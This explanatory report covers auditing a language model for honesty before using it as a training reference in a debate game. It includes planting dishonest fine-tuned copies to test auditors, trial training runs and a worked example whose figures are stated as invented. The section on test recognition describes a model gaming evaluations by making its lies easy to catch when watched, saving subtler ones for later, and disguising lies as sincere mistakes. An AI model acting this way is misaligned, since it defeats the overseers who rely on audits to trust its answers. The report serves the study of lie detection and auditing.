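If an audit finds no lies, the candidate may be honest or the audit may be poor. Developers can test the audit by making dishonest copies of the candidate and giving them to auditors who don't know which copies are dishonest. If the auditors identify all of 20 planted copies, the developer can be 95% confident that they would catch at least 86% of copies made in the same way. The test should also include some honest copies, to measure false alarms.

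It is hard to make a copy that really lies, because a model fine-tuned to say something false may come to believe it or may produce it as a reflex. To avoid this, Cooney started with a prompt describing a hidden behaviour, such as knowing that the user is a woman and denying it. He collected the model's answers to about 2,000 questions under this prompt, had another model edit them lightly, and fine-tuned on the result with the prompt removed. He then tested whether the belief affected other answers. For instance, a model that believes the user is a woman should choose the feminine form when asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French. On these tests, the better of his two base models acted on the planted gender 78% of the time.

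Cooney acknowledges a circularity in this work. To prove that a planted model is lying, its makers must detect the lie somehow, so every planted lie is detectable by some method and may be easier to find than the lies that matter most. Cooney thinks lie detectors could still help as one auditing tool among many, but tests on planted copies measure the detection rate only for familiar lies and give a rough upper limit on the rate for others.

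### Short trial runs of the game

The most direct way to find the lies that training would reinforce is to run the game briefly, then discard the trained model. At a ratio of 10, training raises a lie's probability from one in a million to 2.2%, so a sample of about 140 answers will probably include it. The tester can then score that lie under the candidate to find out how likely it was before training. The trial makes up for the main weakness of scoring, which is that testers can only score lies they have thought of.

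The trial should use questions whose answers the tester knows but the judge does not. Testing with a weaker penalty than the developer plans to use also makes sense, because it reveals lies that the planned penalty would only just prevent.

A short run may never produce a rare lie, in which case training can't reinforce it. The tester can therefore start the trial from a copy trained to lie, while still penalising divergence from the original candidate. Changing the starting point doesn't change the penalised optimum, which depends on the reference. If the copy returns to honesty, that is good evidence that the game and the penalty together favour honesty. If it keeps lying, it may be stuck, so the tester should score its most common lies before drawing a conclusion.

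There seems to be no published trial of this kind on a candidate reference. Cundy and Gleave's comparison of penalty strengths on DolusChat comes closest.

### Whether the candidate can recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better during it. Cooney suggests that a capable model could make its lies easy to detect during an evaluation and save subtler ones for later, making the detector look better than it is. He knows of no direct study of this in lie detection, but thinks it may be easier to counter than other strategic behaviour in tests, because researchers can check whether a model has evaded a detector and train against that.

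A reference is easier to audit than a deployed assistant in one respect, because during training the developer uses it only to calculate probabilities for given texts. The same weights and text give the same probabilities in an audit as in training. If the audit uses exactly the game's prompts, the candidate cannot distinguish the audit from training.

This protects direct scoring and sampling, but not every part of the audit. A model could distinguish neutral questions about its beliefs from the game and give the same false answer to both, making its lies look like mistakes. The game's text will also change as the trained model finds new arguments, so the developer should save speeches from later in training, score the reference on those as well, and stop training if the reference has started giving high probability to claims it believes are false.

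### One audit from start to finish

Suppose a developer has fine-tuned a candidate on honest demonstrations and wants to use it as the reference in a game about chemistry, in which a solver answers and a critic objects. Rewards run from 0 to 1 and the planned penalty strength is 0.2, so $D/\beta$ is at most 5 and the tolerance is 6.8 lies in 100,000 answers. The tests that need the fewest answers come first, so that a candidate that fails on a few hundred answers can be rejected before the developer draws tens of thousands. The results below are invented.

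1. **Matched answers.** The developer scores true and false answers to 1,000 questions that chemists have settled since the candidate's training data ended. A gap of 9.6 nats keeps the false answer under 1% after training, and 990 questions pass. This licenses further testing, but not training.
2. **Beliefs.** On eight of the other ten questions, the candidate gives the same false answer when asked neutrally. These look like sincere mistakes, and because the penalty would preserve them anyway, the developer removes that subject from the game. On the remaining two, the candidate knows the truth, so the developer fine-tunes it again and repeats both tests with new questions. This time it passes.
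3. **Planted lies.** The auditors combine a judge model, a probe and human readers, and catch 80 of 100 lies planted in transcripts. Allowing for chance, the developer assumes they catch 70%. This doesn't license anything about the candidate, but it raises the number of clean answers needed from 44,000 to about 63,000.
4. **Sampling.** The solver gives 63,000 answers to fresh questions with no lie found, which puts its lie rate within the tolerance. The critic makes up 20 quotations in its first 1,000 speeches. At a lie rate of 2%, training could raise its rate to 75%, so the developer stops testing it. The candidate can serve as a reference for the solver only, and the critic needs a different reference or a game that lets it agree.
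5. **A trial run.** Starting from a solver trained to lie, with the penalty strength halved to 0.1, the trial turns up a new lie: that the main study against the solver's answer has been retracted. It works only on the one question in 100 that depends on a single study. The candidate tells this lie once in 5,000 answers to such questions, too rarely for the sampling to have found it. At the planned strength, training would raise it to 2.9% on those questions, or 0.03% overall.

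The developer could accept that average, or keep the lie under 1% even on the affected questions by raising the penalty strength to about 0.26 or giving the judge a program that looks up retractions. Either way, the audit justifies training the solver with this judge on questions like these, as long as the developer keeps checking its speeches. It doesn't justify weakening the penalty later, because at a strength of 0.1 the tolerance would fall to 4.6 in ten million, and the same auditors would need more than nine million clean answers.
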